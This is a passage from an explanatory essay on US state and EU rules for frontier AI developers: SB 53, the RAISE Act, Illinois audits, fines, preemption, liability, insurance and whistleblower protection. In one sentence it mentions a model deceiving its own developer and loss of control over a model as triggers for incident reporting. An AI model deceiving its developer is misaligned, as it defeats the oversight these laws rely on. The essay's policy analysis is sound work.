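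Even so, since the start of 2026 a board that ignores its company's framework breaks a Californian statute, not just a voluntary promise. A knowing breach therefore violates the directors' duty of loyalty, and their duty of oversight requires them to have some way of learning about breaches. A stockholder who sued might not recover much, though, if the breach cost the company only a small fine.

A company can also change its framework. All three laws give it 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it might argue that it could weaken the framework, release a model under the weaker version, and publish the change afterwards. A court might answer that the published version applies until the company replaces it.

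The state laws do compel one costly safety measure, disclosure. Suppose the imaginary developer's test shows that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Securities law might let the company say nothing about its tests. But if it releases the model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, though it may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. The law also forbids it to mislead anyone, shareholder or not, about catastrophic risk.

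If the developer postpones the release, it has much less to report. A "critical safety incident" requires death or injury resulting from theft of the model or loss of control over it, harm from a realised catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A bad test result does not meet this definition, and the July attack on Hugging Face may not have either, since it apparently injured nobody. California does require developers to send its Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

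From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

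California's SB 813 might eventually supply the auditors. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", but explicitly does not require developers to hire one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a voluntary framework.

### What the drafters removed

Lawmakers considered stronger rules. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after negotiating amendments that removed the ban.

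The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final law omits the independent audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that California's SB 53 likewise omits the compulsory audits and "kill switch" in earlier proposals.

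In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a statement about its owners, offices and contacts before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but neither state can refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or about $90,000 for three months.

### Comparing the fines with the delay

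The imaginary developer has revenue of $60 billion, and the delay costs its investors $20 billion. The sanctions look like this beside that cost, if Europe accounts for a fifth of the company's business:

| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Share of the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one violation in California | $1 million | 0.005% |
| Maximum for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.015% |
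| Maximum European fine | $1.8 billion | 9% |
| Three months without the new model in Europe | About $4 billion | 20% |
| Permanent loss of the European market | About $300 billion | 1,500% |

At California's maximum fine, the company would have to commit 20,000 violations before its fines equaled the cost of the delay. The state laws would require the delay only if the company's own framework did.

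The European fine is closer to being effective than it looks, because the delay also saves investors $15 billion by making a disaster less likely. A further $5 billion penalty for releasing at once would be enough to make them prefer waiting. That equals a fine of 8.3% of revenue, if the company is certain to pay it. With the European fine of 3%, the company still gains $3.2 billion by releasing at once, and more if it expects to escape the fine or negotiate it down.

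Losing the European market would matter more to a developer than the fine, but only if the loss lasted. If the Commission kept the model out only until the company finished its three months of repairs, the developer could release it everywhere else in the meantime. Europeans would still be exposed to a disaster that began in another country. A permanent ban would cost the company more than delaying the release everywhere, even if Europe made up only 2% of the company's value. But a ban would deprive European customers of the product, so a developer might doubt that the Commission would go that far.

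Directors must obey a clear requirement however small the fine, so larger fines matter mainly where the law is vague. The EU's duty to "mitigate" systemic risks is vague enough that a company's lawyers can argue the company already meets it, and the size of the possible fine affects how cautious their advice will be.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state law (preemption). It had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December, when Keith (2026) reported on the debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The closest it came to blocking state laws was a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025.

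The Trump administration then tried other ways to block state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. It is right about the order, because a president can't repeal a state statute. A court could still strike one down for conflicting with the Constitution or a federal law.

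Federal pressure can stop a state safety bill without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

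Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, the main proposal in Congress. One clause would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's failed bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

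In November Trahan proposed turning the clause into a floor, so that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. A floor would leave Illinois's audits in place if the federal law required none, but where state and federal rules differed, someone would have to decide which protects people more.

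Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 members in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than Democrats hold.

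Federal agencies can also affect state rules through their purchases. SB 53, for example, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

### Paying for harm

People injured by a model can sue its developer for damages whether or not a safety statute applies, and the three state laws on developers leave those claims intact. In a negligence suit, they must show that the developer took less than reasonable care and that this caused their injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. By that test, a developer that refused the imaginary delay would be negligent, because the delay costs $20 billion and prevents $50 billion of expected harm.

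In a real case the plaintiffs would struggle to prove those figures. They would also have to show that three months' work would have prevented their injury. If a terrorist used the model to make a weapon, the developer would blame the terrorist, and New York's law expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible. The developer's own framework and test reports could help the plaintiffs, because a company that ignored its own rules looks careless. Under SB 813, proof that a company passed an audit is relevant to such a case but doesn't settle it.

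Product liability avoids some of these problems. A seller can be liable for a defective product even if the seller was careful. For design defects, however, many American courts ask whether a safer alternative was practical, which brings back much of the negligence test. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The EU has settled the question by extending its product liability rules to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026.

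In March 2026, two juries found against companies that build AI, though both cases concerned social media. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently designed apps that harmed a young user, and awarded her about $6 million. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety, and imposed $375 million in penalties under consumer law. The New Mexico penalty was so large because the court could count thousands of violations. SB 53, California's AI statute, sets a maximum of $1 million for one violation. California's suit against OpenAI also relies partly on consumer law, so it could cost OpenAI more than a case under SB 53.

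In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, the largest payment by an AI developer so far, for books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This came to about $3,000 a book. Copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove their individual losses. No law sets a similar range for someone who claims that a model made a disaster more likely.

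### Punishing near misses

All these claims weaken once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, and if everyone died there would be no lawsuit. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts act earlier, while the company can still pay. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

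Suppose that releasing at once creates a 3% chance of the disaster and a 30% chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. The delay lowers these to 2% and 20%. In the disaster, $3.5 trillion of the $5 trillion harm would go unpaid. The smaller accident is ten times as likely, so the court would charge a tenth of that sum, $350 billion, if it happened. The delay lowers the chance of having to pay this by ten percentage points, which saves investors $35 billion. With the $15 billion they already save, investors gain $50 billion from the delay, the same as society does.

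American law makes this hard. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of harm, punitive damages of nine times that would be $9 billion. The prospect of paying them would raise the investors' gain from $15 billion to only $15.9 billion, less than the $20 billion cost. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, and experts' estimates would differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

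Weil's proposal also depends on there being smaller accidents. It gives little protection against a model that behaves well until it does something catastrophic.

### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could make developers insure against the harm they cause. Since the imaginary developer could not afford full cover, a realistic law would require much less. A compulsory $10 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of a $5 trillion loss, but it would still help victims of ordinary accidents. An insurer with $10 billion at stake would also want to see the developer's test results.

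The United States insures nuclear power stations in this way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each large reactor currently buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give developers a reason to care about one another's precautions. But the act also caps the industry's liability, so nobody in it has a financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

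Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary company policies. Insurers have few past accidents from which to calculate a price, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. If no insurer would sell the cover, a law requiring it would in effect ban new models, and lawmakers who want a ban should impose it openly.

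### Employees as witnesses

A regulator, an injured customer and a stockholder all need to know what the company knew, and the people who ran the tests can tell them. Employers can discourage them from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after reporters revealed it.

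SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts or retaliation to silence employees who reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary relief during the case and make the company pay the employee's legal fees if it loses.

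Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them every month, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could matter as much as the protection from dismissal, because directors receive the warnings and a stockholder may be able to inspect the papers that record them.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who notices a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. It doesn't cover going to the press. Illinois has copied most of these rules but not the one on the burden of proof, and New York's act has none of them.

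An employee who believes that the company has also misled investors can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. These awards may be a stronger incentive than the state laws offer, but only if the hidden danger matters to investors.

### The case against mandates

One objection is that lawmakers would set standards too early. A statute that named today's tests, like a charter that did, could soon oblige companies to spend three months on work that made nobody safer. The state laws avoid this by letting companies write their own plans, which is also why they compel so little. Their computing threshold could also become outdated if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027,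 but the legislature would have to adopt them.

Giving an official the power to stop releases might work better than a list of tests, because the official could respond to new evidence. But the official could also be wrong or favour a company with friends in government, so the law would need to require written reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court.

Critics also expect large companies to shape the rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want, often because it keeps competitors out. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million, but less than 0.01% of the imaginary developer's. Matt Schruers, whose trade association represents large technology companies, told the December panel that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most.

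The history of SB 53 only partly supports the theory. Anthropic backed the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the California State Assembly. Schruers's association would support it only with amendments. If the largest companies had designed the law to exclude rivals, their trade groups would probably have been more supportive. The $500 million threshold also exempts most start-ups from the heaviest duties. Capture is a more serious danger for a future licensing system, in which established developers would supply most of the experts.

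The industry also points to the cost of slower progress. The chief economist of Schruers's association estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster growth. Broadband Breakfast cautioned that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and the association counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a few laws on catastrophic risk.

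The hardest objection to answer is that foreign rivals could cancel much of a law's benefit. If a law made American developers wait three months before releasing a model, it would not bind a Chinese laboratory selling in Asia, which could release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. This is a good argument for keeping compulsory delays short and seeking agreements with other governments. It is a weaker argument against rules on incident reports, whistleblowers and security, which barely slow a developer down. Security rules can also help to stop the same rivals from stealing a model's design. New York's act applies to any frontier model deployed or operating in the state, including those from foreign developers.
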